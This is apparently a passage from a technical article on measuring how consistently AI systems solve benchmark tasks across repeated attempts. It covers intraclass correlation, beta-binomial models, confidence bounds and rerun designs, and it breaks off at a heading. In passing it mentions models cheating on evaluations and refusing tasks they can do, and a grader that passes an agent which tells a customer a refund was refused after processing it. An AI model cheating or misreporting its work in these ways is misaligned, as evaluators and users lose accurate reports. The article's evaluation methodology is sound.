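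Their conclusion fits the numbers, although pass@20 had little room to rise. The base model had already solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, leaving only 54 unsolved. After training, the model solved 19 of these at least once. Some of the 19 may reflect luck, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a task fails 20 times in a row 36% of the time. The observed success rate fell on 126 tasks after training, though many of the individual changes, in both directions, are small enough to be noise.

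Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also raise success rates that start at zero. Sceptics point to the finding, mentioned earlier, that gains at small k often don't carry over to large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a training signal on the hardest problems and argues that a suitable curriculum can get around it.

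Wang and colleagues propose another route, in which training on sub-tasks that a model already solves sometimes could let it combine them into solutions it never produced before. The effect could be large because the success probabilities of independent parts multiply. If a task has five independent parts and the model succeeds at each 30% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.2% of the time. Raising the rate for each part to 90% raises the rate for the whole task to 59%. An evaluator who tracked only the full task would see that jump without seeing the improvement in the parts.

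Zhai and colleagues report new abilities in an agent trained to search. On questions that needed two searches in sequence, the base model solved 77 of 100 at least once in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 81. But on a single attempt the trained model did slightly worse, at 33.5% against the base model's 36.3%, the reverse of the usual pattern. On mathematics problems without the search tool, both solved 84 of 100.

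The evidence for an expansion is weak. Five search questions became solvable and one stopped being solvable, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. Also, 64 failures don't show that the base model could never solve a question, because a task with a 1% success rate fails 64 times in a row about half the time. The paper's comparison with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, is more convincing. After training on the same 200 problems, the reinforcement-learning model solved nine search questions that the supervised model never solved, while the supervised model solved only one that the reinforcement-learning model didn't. So the training method can change which tasks have a success rate of zero, but it remains unclear how often reinforcement learning raises a task's success rate from zero.

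### Zeros and ones that come from the measurement

Some success rates of zero or one come from systematic faults in the evaluation and don't reflect the system's ability. If a task needs a file that doesn't exist, for example, every system fails every attempt. Random faults make the clustering near zero and one less sharp. If a server crashes at random in 5% of attempts, a task with p = 1 shows a rate of about 0.95.

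Li and colleagues removed tasks with broken tools, inconsistent starting records or ambiguous goals, and checked each remaining task by hand. Their scoring counts an API error or a crashed test as a failed attempt. But in an audit of 9,157 conversations from the suite, only 63 (0.7%) ended in technical errors, too few to explain many success rates of zero.

The simulated user is another possible source of failure. Two AI judges flagged 6.3% of its 19,390 follow-up messages for unsupported or contradictory claims. A made-up detail could lead an agent to the wrong record even if the agent made no mistake. The true rate is probably lower, because human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they checked. The judges flagged 24% of messages in conversations with GPT-5.2 and 2% in those with Claude Opus 5, so these errors could lower some models' scores more than others'.

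Refusals can make a model's observed success rate zero on a task it can reliably solve. Suppose a model completes a hacking task 95% of the time when it tries, but refuses to start in 95% of attempts. Its observed success rate would average about 5%, and ten attempts would more often than not include no successes. Some evaluators also record a zero when a model cheats, even if it could have solved the task honestly.

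A low limit on searches or messages has a similar effect. In Zhai and colleagues' experiment, search limits kept success rates near zero on questions that the same model could answer with one or two more searches. In Thinkingbox-Bench, a conversation ends after ten follow-up messages from the simulated user, and the grader then scores whatever the agent has done. An agent that works correctly but asks for one detail at a time could run out of turns.

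These faults make it risky to treat every run of failures as a lack of ability. Lee interprets three failures in three attempts at a task as a capability gap. Some must be, but a model also fails a task with p = 0.3 three times in a row about a third of the time, and it always fails a broken task.

False success rates of one come from graders that accept too much. If a grader only checks that nothing went wrong, an agent can pass by doing nothing, and the task looks reliably solved for every system. Li and colleagues checked their graders for this fault. They also compared their full database check with weaker tests, such as whether the agent ended the conversation cleanly after changing at least one record. Many attempts that failed the full check passed the weaker tests. An evaluator using those tests could have recorded a consistent mistake, such as always changing the wrong customer's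 booking, as consistent success.

Even the full check doesn't cover the agent's final message in 477 of the 507 tasks, so an agent can process a refund correctly, tell the customer that it was refused, and still pass.

### When rates land in the middle

A task has a middling success rate only if something varies between attempts and changes the outcome. Language models' output varies a lot because they usually choose each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated attempts at the same software task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For one model, the median attempt pair first differed at the fifth token. At temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, the first difference came at token 56. Attempts still differed because rounding and the way servers batch requests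 cause small variations.

A small difference between two attempts sometimes decides whether they succeed. In two attempts to add a feature to Django, a web framework, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens at temperature zero. One attempt then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

Early differences between attempts can't be enough to produce a middling success rate, because attempts at a very easy task also differ in wording from the start, and they all succeed. The differences have to lead to a choice that affects whether the attempt succeeds, and the system has to be capable of choosing either rightly or wrongly.

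Lee disputes that early choices decide the outcome. Among model–task pairs with both successes and failures, attempts that began with a less common tool succeeded 51% of the time, so the first tool used did not predict the outcome. Successful and failed attempts used similarly typical sets of tools through the first half of the run, and a clear gap appeared only near the end. Lee concludes that agents drift off course gradually.

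The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they seem, because Lee's measure records only which tools an agent used, not how it used them. Both Django attempts began with the same tool, a command line, and differed only in where they searched, so Lee's method would have missed that early difference. Agents may also turn to unusual tools late in a failed run because the run is already going wrong, in which case the drift is partly a symptom. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured feature of a run could cause both the drift and the failure.

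Variation can also come from outside the model. The simulated user in Thinkingbox-Bench phrases its replies differently from one attempt to the next, so an agent that handles some phrasings but not others gets a middling success rate even if its behaviour is consistent.

The choice of tasks also affects how many success rates fall near zero or one. Li and colleagues built their training set by dropping tasks that a model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. An evaluation suite built this way would have few rates near zero or one for that model, but a much stronger or weaker model could still have many on the same tasks.

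## How repeated attempts reveal the pattern

An evaluator has to run the same tasks more than once to find out whether a suite's success rates are bimodal, skewed or all alike. Suppose a system attempts each of the 50 tasks in the running example once and solves two. In pattern B, the system solves two tasks on every pass. In pattern A, the number solved varies from pass to pass, but two is still the most likely result, with a probability of 28%.

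Adding more tasks wouldn't reveal the pattern. The chance of success on one attempt at a randomly drawn task is m, however widely p varies, so a single pass over 5,000 tasks is equivalent to 5,000 tosses of a coin with a 4% chance of heads, whichever pattern holds. Singh and Singh note that a fixed list of named tasks is formally different, because each task's results carry information about its own p. With one attempt per task, though, the estimate of every p is either zero or one.

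### What a second attempt adds

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, works out what an evaluator learns from two attempts per task. The chance of two successes is pass^2, the mean of p², and the chance of exactly one is twice the mean of p(1 − p). For the three patterns, taking the rates in B and C at face value, the expected numbers of tasks are:

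| Result of two attempts | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.08 | 2 | 1.1 |
| One succeeds | 3.84 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Neither succeeds | 46.08 | 48 | 47.1 |

In pattern A, the chance that the model solves at least one of the 50 tasks twice is under 8%, so solving two tasks twice each would be strong evidence against this pattern.

The mean of p and the mean of p² together give the intraclass correlation, ρ:

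ρ = (mean of p² − m²) / (m(1 − m)).

The share of the variance due to task differences, ρ, is also the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task. It is 0 in pattern A, 1 in pattern B and 0.53 in pattern C. The repeat success rate is m + ρ(1 − m), where m is the mean success rate, so it is almost equal to ρ when m is low.

A low mean and a low correlation can together rule out reliably solved tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of the 26 questions in the hardest level of GAIA. The model averaged 6.6%, with an intraclass correlation of 0.304. The mean alone would allow one reliably solved question. But together the two figures imply that p², the square of the success rate on a question, averages about 0.023. A reliably solved question has a p² of at least 0.81, so there could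 be at most 26 × 0.023/0.81, or about 0.7, such questions. Since this is less than one, GPT-4o solved none of them reliably.

At higher correlations, two attempts per task often can't show whether the system solves some tasks reliably, and a third can help. Liu proves bounds on the mean of p³ given the means of p and p². With pattern C's values, the system would solve between 1.2% and 2.2% of tasks on all three attempts. At the low end, it solves about 7% of tasks 55% of the time and never solves the others. At the high end, it always solves about 2% of tasks and solves each of the others about 2% of the time.

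### Separating run noise from task differences

To separate real differences between tasks from luck, the evaluator estimates how much variance in the observed rates luck alone would produce and subtracts it. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) first calculate the variance of the observed rates across tasks. They then estimate the noise in a single attempt by averaging r(1 − r) × n/(n − 1) over the tasks, where r is a task's observed rate and n is the number of attempts per task. They divide this noise by n to get the variance expected from luck, and subtract it from the variance of the observed rates.

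In pattern A's typical results, the observed rates have a variance of 0.0037. Luck alone would produce a variance of 0.0039, so the estimated variance from task differences is slightly negative, and evaluators normally set it to zero. Luck accounts for none of the variance in pattern B and about a tenth of it in pattern C, where the estimated intraclass correlation is 0.48.

Mustahsan and colleagues leave out the subtraction when they calculate the variance between tasks. This makes little difference with 64 attempts per question, but with ten, their formula would give pattern A a correlation of 0.09 when the true value is zero.

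The repeat success rate needs the same care, because calculating it from observed rates gives 0.13 in pattern A. Using the standard estimator of pass^2, which counts pairs of successful attempts, lowers this to 0.033, close to the true 0.04. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) uses the same counting method for every power of p up to the number of attempts.

The separation also matters for the error bar on the suite mean. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with success probabilities drawn evenly between zero and one, and made 20 attempts at each. The mean was 48%. Treating the 400 outcomes as 400 different tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Grouping the outcomes by task gave a standard error of 7.3 points for performance on the wider population of tasks, almost all of it from having only 20 tasks. The error from luck alone was 2.0 points.

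### A problem from psychological testing

Statisticians studied this problem long before anyone evaluated AI agents. In the 1960s, the psychometrician Frederic Lord wanted to know how ability varied across a large group of people who had each answered only a few questions. In an AI evaluation, the tasks correspond to Lord's people and the attempts correspond to his questions.

Estimating each p from its observed rate and plotting the results is a poor way to recover the spread. According to Tian and colleagues, that method's error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of attempts, even with unlimited tasks. They measure error as the average distance the estimated probabilities would have to move to match the true ones. Their own method finds a distribution whose averages of p, p² and so on match the estimates, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/t with enough tasks.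 They also prove that, for the least favourable distribution, no method can have an expected error below 1/(4t).

With ten attempts, the limit of 1/(4t) is 0.025. Patterns A and B are 0.077 apart by the same measure, so the limit doesn't prevent an evaluator from telling them apart. The method's guarantee is far weaker because it includes a term that grows like 3^t divided by the square root of the number of tasks. It gives no useful bound for ten attempts at 50 tasks.

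*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) analyses an alternative that works better with many attempts. This method searches all distributions of p for one that makes the observed counts most probable. For pattern C's counts, it puts 2% of tasks at p = 1 and the other 98% at p = 0.02. It finds the reliably solved task but merges the ten tasks with one success and the 39 with none, since luck could easily explain the difference. Vinayak and colleagues note that several distributions can tie for the best fit.

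Recovering the exact list of success probabilities is much harder. *Algebraic and Analytic Approaches for Parameter Learning in Mixture Models* (Krishnamurthy, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2020) gives a sufficient number of samples for cases where the probabilities take a few values on a regular grid. For two values on a grid of tenths and ten attempts per task, the formula gives more than 10^50 tasks, ignoring constant factors. Far fewer might be enough, but an evaluator with 50 tasks should estimate something simpler, such as the share of tasks with a success probability above 0.9.

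### The beta-binomial model

A common shortcut is to assume that the distribution of p has a particular shape with two adjustable parameters, α and β. The beta-binomial model has two stages. Each task gets its success probability from a beta distribution, whose density at p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). The system then makes n attempts at the task, each succeeding with that p. The chance of exactly c successes is

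(n choose c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β), the beta function, is the area under p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1) between zero and one.

The mean of p is α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). When α and β are both large, almost every task has a p close to the mean, as in pattern A. When both are close to zero, almost every task has a p close to zero or one, as in pattern B.

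The density peaks at 0 if α is below 1, and at 1 if β is below 1. If both parameters are below 1, the distribution is bimodal. If α is below 1 and β is above 1, the distribution is skewed, with its density falling from a peak at 0 towards 1. At a mean of 4%, β is below 1 only when the intraclass correlation exceeds 0.49.

An evaluator can fit the model by hand from estimates of m and ρ by calculating s = 1/ρ − 1, then α = m × s and β = (1 − m) × s. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) instead look for the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. This also works when some tasks have more attempts than others.

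If the mean success rate is 4% and the intraclass correlation is 0.744, the median that Zhou and colleagues measured for language models on programming problems, then s is 0.344, α is 0.014 and β is 0.33. Integrating the density puts 93.7% of tasks below p = 0.1, 4.4% between 0.1 and 0.9, and 1.9% above 0.9. A suite of 50 tasks would contain about one reliably solved task on average, and 62% of such suites would contain at least one.

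The result is very sensitive to the correlation:

| Intraclass correlation, at a mean of 4% | α | β | Share of tasks above 0.9 | Expected number in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.304 | 0.092 | 2.20 | 0.03% | 0.02 |
| 0.53 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.6% | 0.3 |
| 0.744 | 0.014 | 0.33 | 1.9% | 1.0 |

### Where the fit misleads

The row for 0.53 has the same mean and intraclass correlation as pattern C, but the model predicts only 0.3 reliably solved tasks, while pattern C has one. A beta distribution can't place one isolated task at p = 1 and almost all the others below 0.1. It spreads some of the success over the middle of the range, where pattern C has no tasks.

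Singh and Singh found the opposite error in public data with 10,000 attempts per problem. On 127 school mathematics problems, the model Llama-3-70B solved one problem in only 13 of its 10,000 attempts and every other problem in more than a fifth of them. They fitted a beta-binomial to the counts that 64 attempts per problem would produce, and used it to forecast the share of problems that would still be unsolved after 1,000 attempts each. The forecast was 0.001%, while the full data gave an estimate of about 0.2%. The fit had missed the single hard problem, just as it can miss a single easy problem in a suite with a low mean success rate. On three other sets of results, the same method overestimated the unsolved share by 6% to 43%.

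When the mean is low, the estimated correlation may also depend on a single task. If pattern C's evaluator had happened to omit the one task that the system always solves, the mean over the other 49 would be 2% and the estimated correlation would be zero, so the model would predict no reliably solved tasks. Zhou and colleagues, whose suite had 99 problems and much higher success rates, still warn that the fit is sensitive when α and β are far below one.

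Some evaluators use the beta-binomial to check models of ability and difficulty, such as the Rasch model. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rediscover known software vulnerabilities, a Rasch model fitted the results much better when success rates could vary around its predictions. Buran and Čadek report the same in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* for a mathematics contest and a suite of tool-use tasks.

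*HoF-Bench* concludes that repeated passes are more correlated than simple binomial sampling allows. This can happen without one attempt influencing the next, because a system may be unusually good or bad at a particular task for reasons that its overall ability and the task's overall difficulty don't capture. Either way, an evaluator can't safely infer from overall ability and difficulty that a weak system fails a given hard task, and has to look at the system's attempts on that task.

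### What a perfect record proves about one task

Suppose a system solves a task in all n attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is p^n. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which that chance is 5%, or 0.05^(1/n). Any smaller p would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time.

After five successes in five attempts, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on a task's success rate is 0.55. After ten in ten it is 0.74, and it takes 29 in 29 to reach 0.90. If one attempt fails, reaching 0.90 takes 45 successes in 46 attempts.

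The usual standard error formula is misleading here. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, success on every attempt makes the estimated standard error zero, but that doesn't establish that p is one.

A test this strict also rejects many tasks that the system solves reliably. At p = 0.95, the system succeeds 29 times in a row only 23% of the time. Publishing the count and its bound is therefore better than publishing a pass or fail verdict, since 28 successes in 29 attempts fail the test but still give a lower bound of 0.85.

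*Bank-World* (2026) tests models on 25 banking tasks, with eight attempts at each. In one setting, Anthropic's Opus passed six tasks in all eight attempts, eleven in only some and eight in none. Eight successes in eight attempts give a lower bound of 0.69 on the success rate, so those six tasks are candidates for reliably solved tasks. According to the paper, its measure of repeated success predicts new attempts only if attempts are independent and the configuration stays fixed. If a provider returned a stored answer to a repeated request, for example, eight successes could provide no more evidence than one.

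### Correcting for the best of many tasks

The bounds above apply to a task that the evaluator chose in advance. If the evaluator runs all 50 tasks and then picks one with a perfect record, that record could have occurred by chance on any of the 50. If every task had p = 0.5, at least one would succeed in all five attempts about 80% of the time. The lower bound for that task would be 0.55, above its true success probability of 0.5.

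Tian and colleagues give an extreme example. Someone flips many coins twice each, and heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails each come up about a quarter of the time. If the coins differed much, matching pairs would be more common than mixed ones, so almost all of the coins must be close to fair. A coin that landed heads twice has an observed rate of 1, but its true probability of heads is probably about 0.5.

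A simple correction, due to the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tasks. For 50 tasks the allowance per task becomes 0.1%, and the bound after n successes in n attempts is 0.001^(1/n):

| Perfect record | Bound for a task chosen in advance | Bound for a task picked from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 5 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 10 in 10 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 20 in 20 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
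| 29 in 29 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 66 in 66 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

This is stricter than it needs to be when the mean is low, because a low mean limits how many tasks can have a substantial chance of a perfect record. The success probabilities of all the tasks sum to N × m, so the expected number of perfect records from tasks with p of t or less is at most N × m × t^(n − 1). In the running example, with ten attempts and t = 0.5, that is 2 × 0.5^9, or about 0.004. A ten-in-ten record in such a suite is very unlikely to come from a task that the system solves only half the time. Tasks with p just under 0.9 are harder to exclude, since the bound at t = 0.9 is 0.77 expected perfect records.

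Another approach uses the results on all the tasks to adjust the estimate for each one. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does this for 57 mathematics problems by fitting a shared beta distribution with parameters α and β. A task with c successes in n attempts then gets its own beta distribution, with parameters α + c and β + n − c, and the estimate of p is the mean of that distribution, (α + c)/(α + β + n). This pulls the estimate away from the observed rate and towards the average for the suite, more strongly when there are fewer attempts.

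The adjustment depends on the fitted parameters, so the problems with the fit also affect it. With a mean of 4% and an intraclass correlation of 0.744, a system that succeeds in all ten attempts at a task has an estimated success rate of 0.97 and a 91% chance of solving the task reliably. With a correlation of 0.304, the same record gives an estimate of 0.82 and a 26% chance. If one or two tasks determine the correlation, as in pattern C, the adjusted estimate is not much more trustworthy than the original record.

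### Running the solved tasks again

The usual advice on how to divide a fixed number of attempts among tasks makes reliably solved tasks harder to find. Mustahsan and colleagues show that the suite mean is most precise when the evaluator spreads the attempts over as many tasks as possible. In their example, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of ten. An evaluator who followed this advice fully would run each task only once and couldn't distinguish pattern A from pattern B.

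A two-stage design avoids most of this conflict. The evaluator runs every task once and then reruns only the tasks the system solved. The first pass gives the suite mean, and the reruns show whether the successes repeat.

The estimate for each rerun task must leave out its first success, because the evaluator chose the task for that success. For a task with p = 0.04, ten reruns have an expected success rate of 4%, but including the first success would raise it to almost 13%. The reruns alone are fresh evidence, so the evaluator needs to correct only for the number of tasks rerun. The success rate pooled across all reruns estimates the repeat success rate, since a task enters the second stage with probability p.

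In the running example, the first pass takes 50 attempts and solves two tasks on average. Rerunning each solved task 29 times brings the expected total to 108 attempts, compared with 1,450 for attempting every task 29 times. To claim with 95% confidence that both tasks have p of at least 0.9, after correcting for testing two tasks, the evaluator needs 36 successes in 36 reruns of each task, which brings the expected total to 122 attempts.

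The evaluator can reduce the number of attempts further by stopping each task at its first failure. In pattern A the reruns fail almost immediately, and the whole evaluation takes about 52 attempts. Stopping early doesn't weaken a claim based on 29 successes in a row, because it can't make such a run more likely. But the success rate on tasks the evaluator abandoned early is no longer a fair estimate of p.

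The number of attempts at each task now depends on the results, so the evaluator can't simply pool all the attempts. In pattern B with 29 reruns, 60 of the 108 attempts succeed, so pooling would give a success rate of 56% for a suite with a mean of 4%. Singh and Singh point out more generally that formulas assuming the same number of attempts at every task don't fit results from such adaptive designs.

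The design misses any task that the system fails on the first pass, which happens 10% of the time when p is 0.9. A second full pass, with reruns for any task solved at least once, cuts the risk to 1% but requires another 50 attempts.

Tasks that the system solves only sometimes are easier to miss than those it solves reliably. If the system has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, a single attempt will fail 70% of the time, but ten attempts will succeed at least once 97% of the time. Because Kazdan and colleagues want to predict success over very many attempts, they spend extra attempts on the tasks that look hardest. An evaluator worried about an attacker who can keep trying also needs those extra attempts.

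Rerunning only the solved tasks also can't correct a false zero caused by a refusal or a broken task, because a task that scored zero isn't rerun. To find these cases, the evaluator has to read the records of some failed attempts.

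## What repeated-run data show

If every task in a suite were equally hard for a system, each task's success probability would equal the suite mean, m. The system would then succeed in all n attempts on a fraction m^n of the tasks, fail in all n on a fraction (1 − m)^n, and have mixed results on the rest. With a mean of 50% and five attempts, 94% of tasks would be mixed. This prediction is an idealized baseline for judging how strongly real results cluster.

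### Coding and security tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested 16 models on the 100 newest free problems from the programming site LeetCode, excluding one because a model's requests for it got no response. Each model wrote a Python solution to each problem five times with each of two prompts, and LeetCode's judge scored the solutions. On average, a model's solutions to a problem all passed or all failed across the five runs for 79.7% of problems.

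If all problems were equally hard, a model would produce that figure only if it succeeded on about 96% or about 4% of attempts. At a mean success rate of 70%, only 17% of equally hard problems would have the same outcome in all five runs. If success probabilities were spread evenly from zero to one, the share would still be only a third. The intraclass correlation, which is zero when all tasks are equally hard, ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo.

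Two features of the study favour consistent results. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, whereas evaluators who measure pass@k commonly use 0.6 to 1.0, and the paper describes the problems as polarised in difficulty. The judge's time limit slightly reduces consistency, because about 7% of runs failed by exceeding it and the same program can meet it on one run and miss it on the next. The 79.7% figure combines problems that always passed with problems that always failed, so it doesn't show how many success rates lie near one.

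Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on 500 software bug fixes. DeepSWE-preview, whose pass^5 was about 30 times the value expected if all tasks were equally hard, had mixed results on 37% of tasks in a typical set of five runs. It solved or failed the rest every time. With equally hard tasks, 87% would be expected to have mixed results. Devstral-2 was more consistent. In the harness that suited it better, it succeeded on 63.5% of attempts, solved 49.1% of tasks in all five runs and had mixed results on 27%. DeepSWE-preview ran at a temperature of 1.0 and Devstral-2 at 0.2, which may explain part of the difference, though the models also differ in many other ways.

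Clustering also shows up in the scores for whole runs. If Devstral-2 had a 63.5% chance of solving each task, its score on 500 tasks would have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points across runs. Its ten actual scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. For DeepSWE-preview, the expected standard deviation is 2.1 points and the actual one is 1.5. The scores vary less than expected because tasks that a system always or never solves add nothing to the variation. One minus the squared ratio of the actual to the expected deviation estimates the intraclass correlation, which is about 0.74 for Devstral-2 and 0.50 for DeepSWE-preview. Ten scores give only a rough estimate, but an evaluator can calculate it without per-task results.

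In *CWE-bench*, an agent must find and repair security holes planted in a real code repository, without being told what or where they are. A repair counts only if it blocks the test exploits and leaves the software working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded on 64.2% of attempts, solved 138 of the 250 tasks on all four attempts, 44 on some and 68 on none. If every attempt at every task had a 64.2% chance of success, the model would be expected to solve about 42 tasks on all four attempts, 203 on some and 4 on none.

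Broken tasks can't explain most of the 68, because other agents repaired 48 of them at least once. Refusals could explain some, since the evaluators counted an attempt as a failure when the model's provider declined the request, for example because a safety filter blocked it.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher average on the same tasks (67.1%), but it repaired fewer of them on all four attempts (132) and had mixed results on 66. For someone who needed repairs to work every time, the lower-scoring system would have handled slightly more tasks.

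These averages are all far above the running example's 4%, but a small coding agent's average is closer. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) built a testing kit for agents that use Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, to fix reported bugs in public Python projects. One agent ran eight times, unchanged, on the same 128 tasks. It solved 10 in all eight runs, 35 in only some and 83 in none.

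Nguyen puts a small model's success rate on such tasks at about one in five, and the counts alone imply a mean between 11% and 32%. If all the tasks were equally hard, a mean in that range would give an expected 0.01 tasks or fewer that succeed in all eight runs. The repeat success rate would also equal the mean, but it must be between 0.59 and 0.89, depending on how the successes were distributed among the 35 mixed tasks.

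The way Nguyen chose the tasks makes this result more convincing. Nguyen fixed the list before running any agent, so nobody picked tasks for being easy or hard for this agent. Each task had also passed a check in which a known correct fix succeeded and an empty one failed, so missing files or impossible tests are unlikely to explain the 83 zeros.

### Tasks with more mixed results

In some kinds of work, results on the same task vary more between runs. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), an agent spends a simulated day in an office job while language models play its colleagues. The tasks are technically easy, but it is hard to know whose approval to seek or what to keep confidential. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on 68.2% of single runs. It solved 50.0% of the 100 tasks in all three runs and 84.0% in at least one, so it solved 34% in some runs but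 not others. If every task had the same 68.2% chance of success on each run, that share would be about 65%.

With three attempts, a task has mixed results with probability 3p(1 − p), so the share of mixed tasks is enough to estimate the intraclass correlation:

ρ = 1 − (share of mixed tasks) / (3m(1 − m)).

For GPT-6.2 Astra, this gives about 0.48. In one task, the agent plays a television programming director whose schedule change displaces an advertiser's show. It passed every check on one simulated day, but on the other two it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed.

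While building the suite, Barres et al. accepted only tasks that at least one of four models had failed at least once. This excluded tasks that all four models always solve, leaving fewer success rates near one. The simulated colleagues in the tasks, who choose most of their own words, also behave differently from run to run, and the language model that grades each check may too.

Consistency can differ just as much between models on a single suite. ScienceIDE-Hard has 85 tasks in which an agent must repair or complete scientific simulation code, for example for ocean currents or astrophysical flows. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's first three valid attempts at each task and found both successes and failures in 28.0% of model–task pairs. One model, Astra, had an average success rate of 63.1% but mixed results on only 8 of the 85 tasks. If each attempt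 at every task had an independent 63.1% chance of success, about 59 tasks would be expected to have mixed results. The correlation between Astra's attempts at the same task works out at about 0.87.

Google's Gemini had mixed results on 33 of the 85 tasks. Its average success rate was below 40%. If all the tasks were equally difficult for Gemini, an average of 40% would give mixed results on 61 of them. An average of 20% would give only 41, so the evidence of clustering is weaker for Gemini than for Astra.

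Astra was sometimes consistently wrong. On one task, it made the same change to a logarithm in all three attempts, in a routine unrelated to the fault. An evaluator who saw only three scores of zero might conclude that the task was far beyond the model, when it had repeatedly edited the wrong routine.

| System and suite | Attempts per task | Average | Solved every time | Same, if equally hard | Never solved | Same, if equally hard |
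|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, bug fixes | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 47.1% | 12.1% |
| Devstral-2, bug fixes | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% | 23.8% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, CWE-bench | 4 | 64.2% | 55.2% | 17.0% | 27.2% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, CWE-bench | 4 | 67.1% | 52.8% | 20.3% | 20.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, CoworkerBench | 3 | 68.2% | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B agent, bug fixes | 8 | about 20% | 7.8% | almost 0 | 64.8% | 17% |

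Success rates can also vary more than models of ability and difficulty predict. Buran and Čadek found this on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and Toolathlon, a suite of tool-use tasks.

### How many perfect records are reliable

A model that succeeds in all three or four attempts at a task may still not solve it reliably. But across a whole suite, the mixed results on other tasks limit how many of these perfect records could be due to luck.

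If a model solves a task 90% of the time, it has a 66% chance of succeeding in all four runs and a 34% chance of a mixed result. A group of such tasks would therefore produce about 1.9 perfect records for every mixed result, and tasks with lower success rates would produce fewer. GPT-6 Astra had 44 mixed results on CWE-bench. Even if all 44 came from tasks it solves at most 90% of the time, those tasks would account for at most about 84 of its 138 perfect records. At least 54 must come from tasks it solves more than 90% of the time.

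This is a minimum, and the true number could be much higher. The estimate assumes independent attempts. It also uses expected counts, so chance could change it by about ten tasks.

For Claude Opus 5.5, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 6 reliably solved tasks, because its 66 mixed results mean that as many as 126 of its 132 perfect records could come from tasks with p of 0.9 or less. The minimum for Devstral-2 is about 50 of 500. It is zero for DeepSWE-preview and for GPT-6.2 Astra on CoworkerBench, since tasks with p of 0.9 or less could account for every perfect record. The number of tasks solved every time is therefore a poor guide on its own to the number solved reliably.

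For the small agent in Nguyen's study, tasks with a success probability (p) of 0.7 or less could account for about two of the ten perfect records, which leaves roughly eight tasks above 0.7. Tasks with p just under 0.9 could account for all ten. Twenty more runs on each of those ten tasks would help show how reliably the agent solves them. Those 200 runs would take less than an hour at the 250 runs per hour that Nguyen reports for the kit.

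### Counting models instead of attempts

Some papers report how many models solve each task. This can look like evidence of reliable success, but it answers a different question.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 professional scenarios in which the obvious reading leads to the wrong analysis. In one, a takeover offer comes with a 48-hour deadline, which suggests that the buyer thinks the company is underpriced. The best model passed 27.9% of the tasks. For 44 tasks, exactly one of the eight best models succeeded.

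Each of those 44 could be a task that one model always solves and the other seven never do, or one that each of the eight models has a one-in-eight chance of solving. A single result from each model doesn't distinguish the two cases, and only in the first does any model solve the task reliably.

Low overlap between models is ambiguous too. Of the tasks that at least one of the top two models passed, both passed 31.7%. Maloo takes this as a sign that different models recognise different problems, which may well be right, but two runs of the same model would overlap just as little if each task passed in one run had a 48% chance of being passed in the other. Repeat success rates near 48% are not unusual, so an evaluator would have to run each model twice before attributing the disagreement to differences between models.

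Together, the eight best models solved 50.7% of the tasks, nearly double the best single score. Part of that gain could come simply from having eight tries. But if each model had a 17.8% chance of solving every task, which is their average success rate, together they would solve about 79%. The lower actual figure shows that some tasks are hard for all eight.

In *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra failed on all four attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 failed on all four. When a model fails a task chosen in advance four times out of four, the 95% upper bound on p, its probability of solving that task, is 0.53. Most of these differences are therefore probably real differences in p, but a few could be bad luck.

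### Suites with low averages

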